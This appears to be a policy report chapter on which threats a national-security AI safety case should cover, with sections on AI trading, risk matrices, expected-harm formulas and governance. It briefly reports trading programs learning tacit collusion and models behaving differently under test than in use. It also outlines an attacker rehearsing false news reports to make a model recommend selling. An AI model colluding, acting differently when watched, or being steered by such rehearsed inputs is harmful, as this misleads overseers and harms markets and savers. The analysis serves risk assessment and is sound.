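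Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four language models and averaged the results. Across versions of the game, the models traded on their private clue 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models disregarded their clue because of others' trades in up to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

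This is good news about one cause of bubbles, but some details are less reassuring. The models relied too much on their own clues, even when earlier trades contained useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profits, as a bank might well do, the models became more willing to follow others when that was profitable. The models also made few rational choices when a red label meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant that it probably wasn't. They seem to have picked up human associations with these colours, which any trader could learn to ignore. If several firms used models with the same quirk, they might all make the same mistake.

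The experiment also leaves out most of what makes correlated selling dangerous. Each model received its own clue, whereas real firms often read the same headline. The models had no debts to repay. Two were versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when many firms rely on similar models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, published in October 2026, reports that no experiment had tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

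Relying on the same model can make many firms sell at once, even if no model copies another. Suppose 20 firms use AI to interpret a rumour, and each system has a 10 percent chance of wrongly advising its firm to sell. If the systems make their mistakes independently, two firms will sell on average, and the chance that more than half will sell is below one in a million. If all 20 firms use a single model that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 will sell at once. A tester who examined only one system would find the same 10 percent error rate in both cases.

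Real models would fall somewhere in between, because firms give them different instructions and data, and the same model can answer the same question differently. Central banks have begun to study this. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the British and German central banks to simulate a market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers aim to compare the agents with simpler rule-following programs, find out what makes the agents act alike and examine whether they amplify stress.

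### Trading systems that collude

A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price has a reason to buy slowly, because a large order would push the price up and reveal what they know. If several traders know the same thing, each is tempted to buy quickly, before the others do. Together they would make more money if they all bought slowly, but in most countries an agreement to do so would be illegal.

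*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether programs could reach the same outcome without an agreement. It simulates a market in which the informed traders are programs that learn from rewards. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the method as Q-learning in an endlessly repeated trading game. In Q-learning, a program keeps a score for each possible action in each situation, updates it after seeing the profit, and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest scores.

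The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they still made more money than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened. In some markets, the programs learned to respond to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively for a while, which made it costly for any of them to stop trading cautiously. In others, aggressive trading sometimes lost money by bad luck and the programs abandoned it too soon, so they all ended up trading cautiously without having learned to punish each other.

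Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues themselves say that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters for the law, since prosecutors may struggle to prove an offence without an agreement, but it matters less to a pension fund, which gets a worse price either way.

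For a safety case, the bigger problem is that these programs were not frontier AI. A hedge fund could build something similar itself, and no claim by the developer of a general-purpose model would cover it. The study also doesn't show how language models would behave in a real market with many competitors. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, nevertheless listed collusion among the dangers of autonomous trading agents, along with greater volatility and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

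Manipulation is easier to test for. Before the flash crash, the British trader Navinder Sarao used a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. He later pleaded guilty in an American court. A developer could give its model an account in a simulated market, tell it to make as much money as possible, and record whether it places such orders. The result would show how the model behaves under pressure to make a profit, but not whether exchanges would catch the manipulation.

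### How an attacker could start a panic

False news can move markets without AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story.

A rumour about a bank could do more lasting harm, because a panic can make it come true. A bank lends out most of its customers' money, so if too many of them want it back on the same day, even a sound bank may have to sell assets at a loss and can fail. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. They had good reason to worry about its losses, so the case shows how fast a run can be rather than how easily an attacker could start one.

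AI could make a bank run even faster. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's concern that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments. For example, an AI agent with access to a customer's account could withdraw savings at 3 am while the customer is asleep.

An attacker might also target the trading systems instead of the public. Suppose a hostile state learns that many funds use the same model to interpret news. It could buy access to the model and privately test thousands of false reports until it found one that reliably made the model recommend selling. There is no public evidence that anybody has done this, and funds give their models instructions that an outsider can't see. But the attacker's preparation would take place on the developer's computers, where no bank or financial supervisor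 could observe it.

### How supervisors judge the danger

The Bank of England has published more on this subject than most supervisors. Its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* explains that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even if each firm manages its own risks well.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused regulators, including the Bank of England, of a "wait and see" approach and asked them to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would bring their services to financial firms under regulators' oversight.

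Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in April. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she said evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could increase rapidly. The Bank was including AI in its scenario analysis and in cyber and operational tests, and was working on simulations of herding. It did not promise the separate AI stress test the committee had asked for, and the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties.

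In a speech that June, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. A joint survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, gave more detail in October. The figures are from Business Quarter.

| What firms' AI agents do | Share of respondents with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
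| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

In November, the Bank's committee still considered agents to have a limited role in the most important financial functions. The survey counts firms, not the money their agents control, and it covers financial services in general. One large fund with a highly autonomous agent could matter more than 50 insurers using agents to sort claims. Firms can also sell at the same time without any autonomous trading. If 30 fund managers ask the same model what a central bank's announcement means, and all follow its answer, their trades will be correlated even though a person approved each one.

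International bodies have expressed similar concerns. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in November 2024 that firms depended on a small number of AI suppliers and that AI could make their trading more alike. It has since drawn up 12 practices for firms adopting AI, covering management oversight, testing and incident handling. The International Monetary Fund concluded in October 2024 that AI could improve risk management and make markets more liquid (easier to trade in). It also expected AI to make markets faster and harder to monitor, and suggested that authorities review their trading halts. Both bodies were warning about possible risks, and neither reported a crisis caused by AI.

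### The case against including it

Finance already has specialised supervisors with legal powers to inspect a bank's records, require it to hold more capital and fine it. Exchanges can stop trading within seconds, and central banks can lend to sound firms that run short of cash. An AI developer can do none of these things. Financial instability is therefore a stronger candidate for exclusion than almost any other threat, if the test is whether another regulator is better placed to address it.

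Share prices can also recover after a crash, so an official should estimate the lost output and jobs rather than the largest fall in prices. The flash crash briefly removed close to $1 trillion from the value of American shares, which would put it far into the top British band for economic cost, but most of that value returned the same afternoon and the lasting cost was small. State laws wouldn't help much in judging the cost, because California's financial threshold refers to property damage, which probably doesn't include investors' losses.

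However, a crash that bankrupts lenders can cause years of unemployment, as the 2008 financial crisis did. Bad loans and heavy borrowing caused that crisis, not automated trading, but it shows how severe financial instability can be once it spreads from market prices to banks. Correlated selling is severe enough to list only if the scenario includes the damage spreading to banks, and the official needs evidence that this is plausible.

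The most serious objection is that a developer cannot find out how a market will behave by testing its model alone. Whether a sale causes a crash depends on how much debt the sellers have, how many other firms are selling and who is willing to buy. The developer knows almost none of this. It might correctly show that its model gives sensible advice to one fund, even though the same advice given to 200 funds would be disastrous. A safety case based on such a test could reassure people about a danger that the developer hadn't examined.

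### The case for including it

People who favour inclusion can reply that supervisors also lack information. A supervisor can see what a bank owns and owes, but may not know which model its staff or suppliers consult. The developer can see how many financial firms use its model and how heavily they use it. If half the funds in a market came to use one model for advice, its developer might know before anyone else.

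That advantage is real but smaller than it first appears. The developer may not know which firms use its model if they reach it through a cloud company or software supplier. It also can't see how much money depends on each answer. Supervisors could ask regulated firms which models they use, but foreign funds might not have to answer, and no supervisor can ask about a private model update that will change every customer's advice overnight.

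Designating AI companies as critical third parties would only partly close the gap. Breeden says the British regime is meant to manage the risks from a failure or disruption of a supplier's services. That would cover a model that stopped working during a trading day, but not correlated selling, in which the model works properly and gives everybody the same advice.

The possibility of an engineered panic strengthens the case further, because a hostile state would look for this kind of shared weakness. A bank can't stop an attacker from rehearsing on somebody else's model. The developer could monitor for accounts that submit thousands of variations of a false market report to find which ones make the model recommend selling. But a fund testing its own system for weaknesses might do much the same, so the developer would need to check who the customer was. If the funds used a model that anyone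 can download, the attacker could rehearse without any developer seeing it.

### Choosing between a safety case, stress tests and trading rules

In a financial stress test, supervisors describe a severe but plausible shock and ask firms how it would affect them. In tests with several rounds, firms first say what they would sell, supervisors work out how those sales would move prices, and the firms then respond to the new prices. Breeden says the Bank has experience of such exercises. They are useful for studying correlated selling because they show how firms affect one another, which a test of a single model cannot do.

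Supervisors would need to adapt these exercises for AI. A risk manager filling in a form may not know how an agent would react, so firms could run the agent itself on the scenario. The results might still mislead, since Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Supervisors could also give several firms' agents the same surprise headline and compare their responses.

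Rules on trading firms work better against faults within a single firm than against correlated selling. European rules, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, require firms that use trading algorithms to test them, limit their orders and be able to cancel all orders at once. Such limits would have stopped Knight's old program long before it had traded for 45 minutes. But every firm could stay within its limits while all of them sold. Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash.

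A safety case is best suited to assessing what a model will do for one customer, including a malicious one. The table lists the tool that seems to suit each scenario best.

| Scenario | Main tool | What the AI developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated selling | Stress tests across many firms, backed by trading halts | Figures on how many financial firms use the model, and tests of how similarly it answers them |
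| Collusion and manipulation | Rules on trading firms and monitoring by exchanges | Tests of whether the model places misleading orders when told to make a profit |
| Engineered panic | A safety case for the attacker's use of the model; deposit insurance and central bank lending to limit a run | Safeguards against false identities, and monitoring for people rehearsing false reports |

An engineered panic is therefore the strongest candidate for inclusion in a safety case, but it may not need its own entry. An attacker who spreads rumours through thousands of false accounts uses the same methods as a foreign state interfering in an election. If covert influence operations are already on the list, the official can add a bank run to the variations testers may choose. Rehearsing false reports to fool trading systems requires different monitoring, so it would need a separate scenario once funds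 let models trade on the news without a person checking.

A safety case can leave collusion to financial regulators. The harm is gradual, the best evidence concerns programs that trading firms could build themselves, and exchanges keep records of who placed which orders.

Correlated selling belongs on the watch list as long as agents have little authority over trades. Developers could give financial supervisors a yearly count of the regulated firms using each model, and advance notice of major updates. They wouldn't have to argue that their models could never contribute to a crash, which none of them could prove. Supervisors could then include the most widely used models in their next stress test. If the test found that a single model's advice could force enough selling to endanger banks, the developer would have a specific risk to address in a safety case, for example by keeping the old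 version available so that its customers didn't all change their advice on the same morning.

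## Turning the judgements into a list

An official who has judged the severity, likelihood, marginal risk and tractability of every candidate threat must still decide which to list. A threat can score high on one criterion and low on another, so the official needs a rule for combining them, and no agreed rule exists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks and few methods for comparing the importance of different scenarios.

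Officials can require a threat to pass every test, add up its weighted scores, or estimate how much harm a safety case would avert, but each method obscures different information.

### Strict tests

Under an all-must-pass rule, a threat goes on the list only if it meets every criterion. OpenAI's five criteria work this way. The rule is easy to explain, and a high mark on one criterion can't make up for failure on another.

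Under the pass-or-fail rule, a threat that narrowly misses one criterion gets the same result as one that fails all five. The rule also doesn't rank the threats that pass, which is a problem if reviewers have time for only some of them.

Every extra test makes it more likely that officials will wrongly exclude a threat. Suppose a threat deserves to pass five tests, and officials have a 90 percent chance of judging each one correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the threat has only a 59 percent chance of getting onto the list.

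Strict tests also let a developer exclude a threat without estimating its size. Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI for modelling a risk only after deciding whether to track it, and for not explicitly estimating the probability and magnitude of harm. If OpenAI leaves out a threat by mistake, it may never produce the estimate that would reveal the mistake.

### Weighted scores

With weighted scores, officials mark each threat on every criterion, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. The Dutch government adopted a security strategy in 2007 that classifies national threats using several criteria, as Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010) describe in *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*. The method allows different sets of weights and includes checks on how much they affect the results.

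Threats with very different marks can have the same total. Suppose officials give marks out of 5 on each of four criteria, and a ship's anchor cutting undersea cables gets 4 for severity, 4 for likelihood, and 0 for both marginal risk and tractability. Its total is 8, the same as a threat with 2 on every criterion, even though a safety case could do nothing about the anchor. If the officials then double the weight on severity, the anchor scores 12 and the other threat scores 10.

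Adding or multiplying the marks also has no clear meaning, because they put things in order but do not measure the distance between them, as Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. In the British bands for deaths, going from 1 to 2 can mean a few dozen more deaths, while going from 4 to 5 can mean hundreds of thousands more, but a total counts each step as one point.

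There is a respectable case for weighted scores. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the project management blog Eight to Late, notes that simple scoring models can outperform intuition if people check the predictions against what happens. But catastrophic AI threats have produced few outcomes to check against, so an official can't yet know whether a scoring system works.

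### How a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk higher

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as "low" or "high". Many governments and companies use risk matrices, and the European Commission's Code of Practice allows developers to express their estimates with them.

In 2008, the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats one of his examples, which compares two fuel leaks using a matrix from an American military standard.

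| Leak | Frequency rating | Severity rating | Matrix result | Fuel lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ounce, five times an hour | Frequent | Negligible | Medium | 52.5 pounds |
| 10 pounds, once a week | Frequent | Marginal or critical | High | 10 pounds |

The matrix gives the higher rating to the leak that loses less than a fifth as much fuel as the other. Both leaks are in the top frequency band, so their ratings don't reflect that one happens 840 times as often.

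The same thing can happen with AI threats. Suppose that over two years, a cyberattack has a 6 percent chance of killing 1,100 people, and an engineered pathogen has a 0.9 percent chance of killing a million. In the British bands, both score 5 for deaths, but the cyberattack scores 4 for likelihood and the pathogen only 2. The cyberattack therefore ranks higher, although its expected death toll is 66 and the pathogen's is 9,000.

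Moving the boundaries between bands cannot remove the problem, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. A 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected loss. Plotted on a graph, all the combinations of probability and loss with that expected loss form a curve. The cells of a matrix have straight sides, so the curve cuts through them, and some risks in a higher-rated cell will be smaller than some in a lower-rated one.

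Cox also proved that any matrix that meets three modest conditions must give its lowest rating to every risk in the lowest likelihood band, however severe. One condition is that every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. This result is awkward for AI, because some of the threats that worry people most are very unlikely and extremely severe.

Matrices do worst when the most severe threats are also the rarest, as is often true of AI threats. They can then do worse than a random ranking. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer. The matrix put the real infections in broadly the right order, but its "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of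 1,000. It misordered infections only when the researchers added hypothetical ones that followed the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

### Estimating the harm a safety case would avert

An official can avoid bands altogether by multiplying four estimates:

**Expected harm averted = likelihood × loss × model's share × avertable share**

Likelihood times loss gives the average loss per year. The model's share is the part of that loss that would not happen without AI, and the avertable share is the part of the model's share that a safety case could prevent with reasonable effort.

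The table applies the formula to six threats. Every number in it is invented. Losses are in billions of dollars and include deaths and other harms converted into money.

| Threat | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Model's share | Avertable share | Likelihood × loss | Harm averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.05% | 50,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
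| Grid cyberattack | 2% | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Persuasion campaign | 20% | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Trading crash | 3% | 300 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Conventional attack | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The trading crash has the third-highest average loss, at $9 billion a year. But AI accounts for only a fifth of that, and a safety case could prevent only a twentieth of AI's part, or $0.09 billion a year. Ranked by harm averted, it falls to fifth place, behind the grid attack and the persuasion campaign. An official who ranked threats only by likelihood times loss would have asked AI developers to work on a problem they can hardly affect.

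Loss of control ranks first by a wide margin, although its likelihood over two years is only about 0.1 percent. That is in the lowest British likelihood band, so a matrix that met Cox's conditions would give it the lowest rating.

Many surveys leave out the last two factors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not ask experts how tractable each risk is, but it did ask how much "pragmatic" measures by governments and organisations would help. With such measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years fell from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17 to 7 percent for competition between developers. These reductions, of roughly two-fifths and three-fifths, are a starting point for estimating avertable shares. They are probably too high for a safety case, which is only one of the measures the experts could have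 had in mind.

The formula is better for ranking threats than for deciding how many to include. Even the conventional attack's 0.005 amounts to $5 million a year, which could easily exceed the cost of a few more months of review. In practice, how many threats a case can cover depends on how many skilled testers and reviewers are available and how long the release can be delayed.

The effort needed to address each threat can also change the order. If the pathogen took 30 person-months to address and the grid attack only 10, addressing the grid attack would avert more harm per person-month.

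### What happens if the persuasion loss is ten times larger

The table puts the loss from a persuasion campaign at $20 billion. That might be a reasonable figure for the cost of a repeated election and some months of political disruption. Someone who thinks it is much worse than that for a foreign state to choose a country's government might put the loss at $200 billion. That would raise the harm averted from 0.12 to 1.2, above the grid attack's 0.8. If reviewers had time for only three threats, persuasion would then replace the grid attack.

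The order of the threats depends on how much somebody thinks a free election is worth, even when nothing about the model, the foreign state or the voters has changed. The formula turns that opinion into a number that looks like a measurement.

Officials can make the judgement easier to see by calculating the loss at which the ranking changes. Here, persuasion ranks above the grid attack if a stolen election is counted as a loss of more than about $133 billion. Ministers then only have to agree on whether a stolen election is worse than losing that much, not on an exact dollar value.

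Other rows contain value judgements that are harder to spot. The pathogen's loss of $10,000 billion could represent 500,000 deaths at $20 million each. At $5 million each, its harm averted would fall from 1.5 to about 0.4, below the grid attack's figure. Expert surveys contain such judgements too. The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put permanent authoritarian rule in the same band as a million deaths, but the paper acknowledges that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

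### False precision and other weaknesses of the formula

Small differences in the results mean very little. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. The errors would usually partly cancel out, so a factor of about nine is more typical. Loss of control would still rank above the conventional attack, because its result is a thousand times higher. But nobody could say whether persuasion (0.12) ranks above the trading crash (0.09).

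Real estimates can easily be this uncertain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its experts' estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. A factor of ten was enough to move persuasion past the grid attack.

For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that estimates of AI risk inform decisions but not determine them. It also warns that strict limits on risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The avertable share is especially easy to understate deliberately, because a developer could keep a threat off the list by claiming that its safeguards would not work. Officials should estimate what a competent developer could achieve, rather than what the developer's current safeguards achieve.

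Averages can also mislead when two factors are related. Suppose half of grid attacks cause losses of $20 billion and half cause $380 billion, so the average is $200 billion, as in the table. If safeguards stop 80 percent of the small attacks and none of the large ones, the average avertable share is still 0.4, but the true figure for harm prevented is 0.08, a tenth of the 0.8 that the formula predicts. The grid attack would then rank below the trading crash.

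The official can fix this by giving small and large attacks separate rows. More elaborate methods, such as the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues discuss, show how each factor depends on the others and update the estimates as evidence arrives. But they need many more estimates from experts, who already struggle to provide four.

Even a correct ranking doesn't always produce the best list. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that working down a list of priorities may not reduce risk the most when the benefits of different measures are correlated. For example, protection against attacks on the grid and on water companies might rely on the same filter for malicious code, so both would fail if attackers got past it. An official who can list only two threats might do better to choose the grid attack and a lower-ranked threat that needs a different safeguard.

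### Persuasion and trading under an all-must-pass rule

The formula rates persuasion and trading almost equally. Strict tests show a larger difference between them, as the table illustrates with a covert election campaign and correlated selling by AI trading systems.

| Test | Persuasion campaign | Trading crash |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm severe enough? | Only if ministers count a changed election result as severe in itself | Yes, if the damage spreads to banks |
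| Is there evidence for each step? | Doubtful, because false accounts may not hold enough voters' attention | Doubtful, because AI agents have little authority over trades |
| Does the model add much? | Yes for small states and rich individuals, less for large states | Unclear, because firms can sell together without AI |
| Can the developer test for it? | Yes, by asking the model to run false identities for a hidden sponsor | No, because tests of one model don't show how a market will react |
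| Would the developer's safeguards help? | Yes, while operators use models that the developer hosts | Very little, because financial supervisors have better tools |

If a doubtful answer counts as a failure, persuasion and the trading crash both stay off the list. But persuasion could pass if ministers decided that elections matter enough and researchers found better evidence that false accounts hold voters' attention. The trading crash would still fail the last two tests, however large the loss.

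The choice of severity threshold can also reverse the comparison. OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, so the invented trading crash, at $300 billion, would meet it, but the persuasion campaign, at $20 billion, would not.

Under the formula, by contrast, a large enough loss can offset low values for almost any other factor. If the trading crash cost $3 trillion, its harm averted would be 0.9 and it would move above the grid attack. This is partly reasonable, because preventing even a small part of an enormous loss is worthwhile. But the result depends on a safety case being able to avert 5 percent of the harm, which no developer can check.

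Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. Officials can first apply strict tests to whether the model adds anything significant and whether the developer's safeguards could noticeably reduce the harm, since a "no" to either would make a safety case pointless. They can then rank the remaining threats by harm averted, estimated as a range. The European Code requires developers to include a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Officials could do something similar by giving more weight to the upper part of each range.

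With this combination, the question about safeguards eliminates the trading crash. Persuasion goes through to the ranking, and its rank depends mainly on how much ministers value an election.

### The three lists

The official's final document should sort the candidates into threats the safety case must address, a watch list, and threats assigned to other bodies, and give a reason for each decision. The table shows a possible version for the six invented threats, assuming reviewers have time for three and ministers put the persuasion loss at $20 billion.

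| Threat | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Must address | It ranks first, and would stay in the top three even if it were five times less likely |
| Engineered pathogen | Must address | It ranks second, and developers can test for it and restrict access |
| Grid cyberattack | Must address | It ranks third, and testers can simulate the attack |
| Persuasion campaign | Watch list | It ranks well below the grid attack at the ministers' valuation, and the evidence on voters' attention is weak |
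| Trading crash | Watch list, with stress tests by financial supervisors | Developers' safeguards would help very little while supervisors have better tools |
| Conventional attack | Assigned to the police, who report any sign that AI is making attacks more frequent | The model adds little, and the police already provide much of the protection |

A threat can be on the watch list even if another body deals with it, as with the trading crash. If ministers had put the loss from persuasion at $200 billion, they would have had to find reviewers for a fourth threat or explain why they were dropping the grid attack.

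The reasons should be specific enough for someone to challenge, so "outside the scope of AI safety" would not be an adequate reason for leaving out the trading crash. A better reason would be that a test of one model cannot show how a market will react, and that supervisors will include the most widely used models in their next stress test. A critic could then dispute the claim about testing or ask whether the stress test took place.

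Developers can still have duties for threats on a watch list. OpenAI keeps the ability to act alone for long periods in its Research Categories, but if a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in any Tracked Category, the company's framework requires a report on safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. An official could similarly require something limited for a threat on the watch list, such as having developers report how many covert influence operations they have found.

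If a threat is assigned to another body, the official should name that body, identify the legal power it will use, and get its written agreement. Otherwise, each organisation may assume that another is dealing with the threat. The body also needs a way to hear from developers. Under Ortega's incident rule, a developer might have no duty to report that its model had helped someone plan a conventional attack, so the official would have to arrange a separate way for the developer to tell the police.

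## Who decides, and when the list is reopened

Even a careful official has to make judgements that the evidence can't settle, such as how bad a stolen election would be or how unlikely a threat must be before it can be ignored. An official who works for a different employer might draw up a different list from the same evidence. So it matters who makes these judgements and how often someone reviews them.

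### Five possible decision-makers

| Body | What it knows best | What it may prefer to leave out | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What its own models can do, including unreleased ones | Threats that would delay a release or need expensive safeguards | Its board and investors |
| Technical institute | How to test models, and how different companies' models compare | Threats it can't test, and findings that might cost it access to models | Ministers |
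| Security agency | What hostile states and groups want and can do | Threats from its own government, and weaknesses it would like to exploit | The government, and usually a committee of legislators that meets in secret |
| Regulator | What every company has reported | Threats outside its legal powers | The legislature and the courts |
| Legislature | What voters will accept | Threats that embarrass the majority or worry an important industry | Voters |

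Developers are often the first to learn of a threat. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing its unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider without access to those models would have had little chance of foreseeing this. But a developer that writes its own list of threats also decides how much testing it must do before it can sell its product.

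Technical institutes hear from both the national security community and companies. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute worked with both. However, the institute relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, and ministers can change its remit without passing a law.

Security agencies know the most about attackers, but developers rarely see that information. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous AI capabilities to stay "locked behind highly classified walls", and argues for a centre where government and industry could share it.

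These agencies can also gain from the weaknesses they find. America's National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications as well as protecting its own country's. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years so that it could use the flaw for spying. After hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England.

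A regulator that receives reports from every company can notice patterns that no single company sees, but it needs staff who can interpret the reports. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice, the chairs of the drafting group warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They asked for a foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

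A legislature has the best claim to decide how much harm a country should tolerate, because voters can remove its members. But it is the slowest of the five, and few legislators could judge whether a test of a model's hacking skill was any good.

Dividing the work makes better use of what each body knows. The legislature could approve the severity thresholds and broad categories, and a regulator could write the scenarios and keep the list. Security agencies would advise on attackers, and the institute would advise on what testers can measure. Developers would have to propose threats they discover but could not remove any from the list. In a country without an AI regulator, a government department could keep the list, preferably one that is not also responsible for promoting the AI industry.

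### Who sets the level of acceptable risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that developers and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power.

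Starr separated the size of a risk from the question of how much risk to accept. Engineers can estimate the first, but Starr thought that in a democracy they should not decide the second. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Because Starr stated a number, anyone could object to it. In today's Britain, that limit would allow almost 7,000 deaths a year, which most people would find far too high.

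Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have skipped this public step and justified this by citing an arms race with China and speculative dangers of human extinction. They also think companies have changed what "safety case" means. In established industries, a safety case shows that a system meets a threshold derived from a level of risk that society has accepted. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to produce targets, and that other companies promised to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without quantifying it. They conclude that appeals to national security have weakened the safety standards that national security depends on.

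Most of their examples are military uses of AI, such as software that recommends targets, which a national security case for a public model would not normally cover. Their point about who sets thresholds still applies to the list of threats, but it is partly out of date because legislators in California and New York have since set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm.

Those numbers define which harms count, but they don't set an acceptable probability for such harms. The EU Code leaves that to each developer, which must describe and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West are still largely right on this point, because no elected official has said whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe is too high.

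Other parts of their argument are less convincing. They regarded many claims about what models could do as speculation, but AISI's cyber tests and the Hugging Face breach have since borne some of them out. A national security case would also be of little use if it left out attackers, even though, as they rightly point out, misuse of technology is nothing new and falls outside traditional safety engineering.

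Agreeing on acceptable risk can take years or decades. A country can't leave its list of threats blank for that long, so officials need provisional thresholds that a legislature can later confirm or change. A clause that makes the thresholds expire after two years would force legislators to review them.

### Why the British and American institutes changed their names

The renaming of two government institutes in 2025 shows how ministers can change which threats officials study without altering any list.

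Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February to reflect a focus on security risks. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, presented the renaming as a way to protect citizens and help the economy grow, and said the institute's work would stay the same.

Critics noted that days earlier the American vice president, JD Vance, had said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Politico, in a headline cited by Khlaaf and Myers West, said that Britain "dances to JD Vance's tune". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the government's decision to exclude bias from the work of its own AI institute. Khlaaf and Myers West add that Vance had also called for reliable power plants, and that safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

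In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would help American companies while checking that their systems were secure.

Critics are right that both Britain and the United States have narrowed their focus, but the American change matters more for a national security list. Britain's institute still studies loss of control and manipulation, while the American instructions named neither loss of control nor persuasion by American models. The focus on "demonstrable" risks no longer justifies leaving out loss of control, because the Hugging Face breach arguably demonstrated part of that threat.

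### What can be published safely

Under Executive Order 14409, the American order on the cyber capabilities of frontier models, the director of the NSA helps set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It wants research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess models independently, while the government keeps the final decision. It also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to models.

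These research centres do not rely on funding from AI developers, which removes one conflict of interest. But they work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they are less independent of the agency whose judgements they would check.

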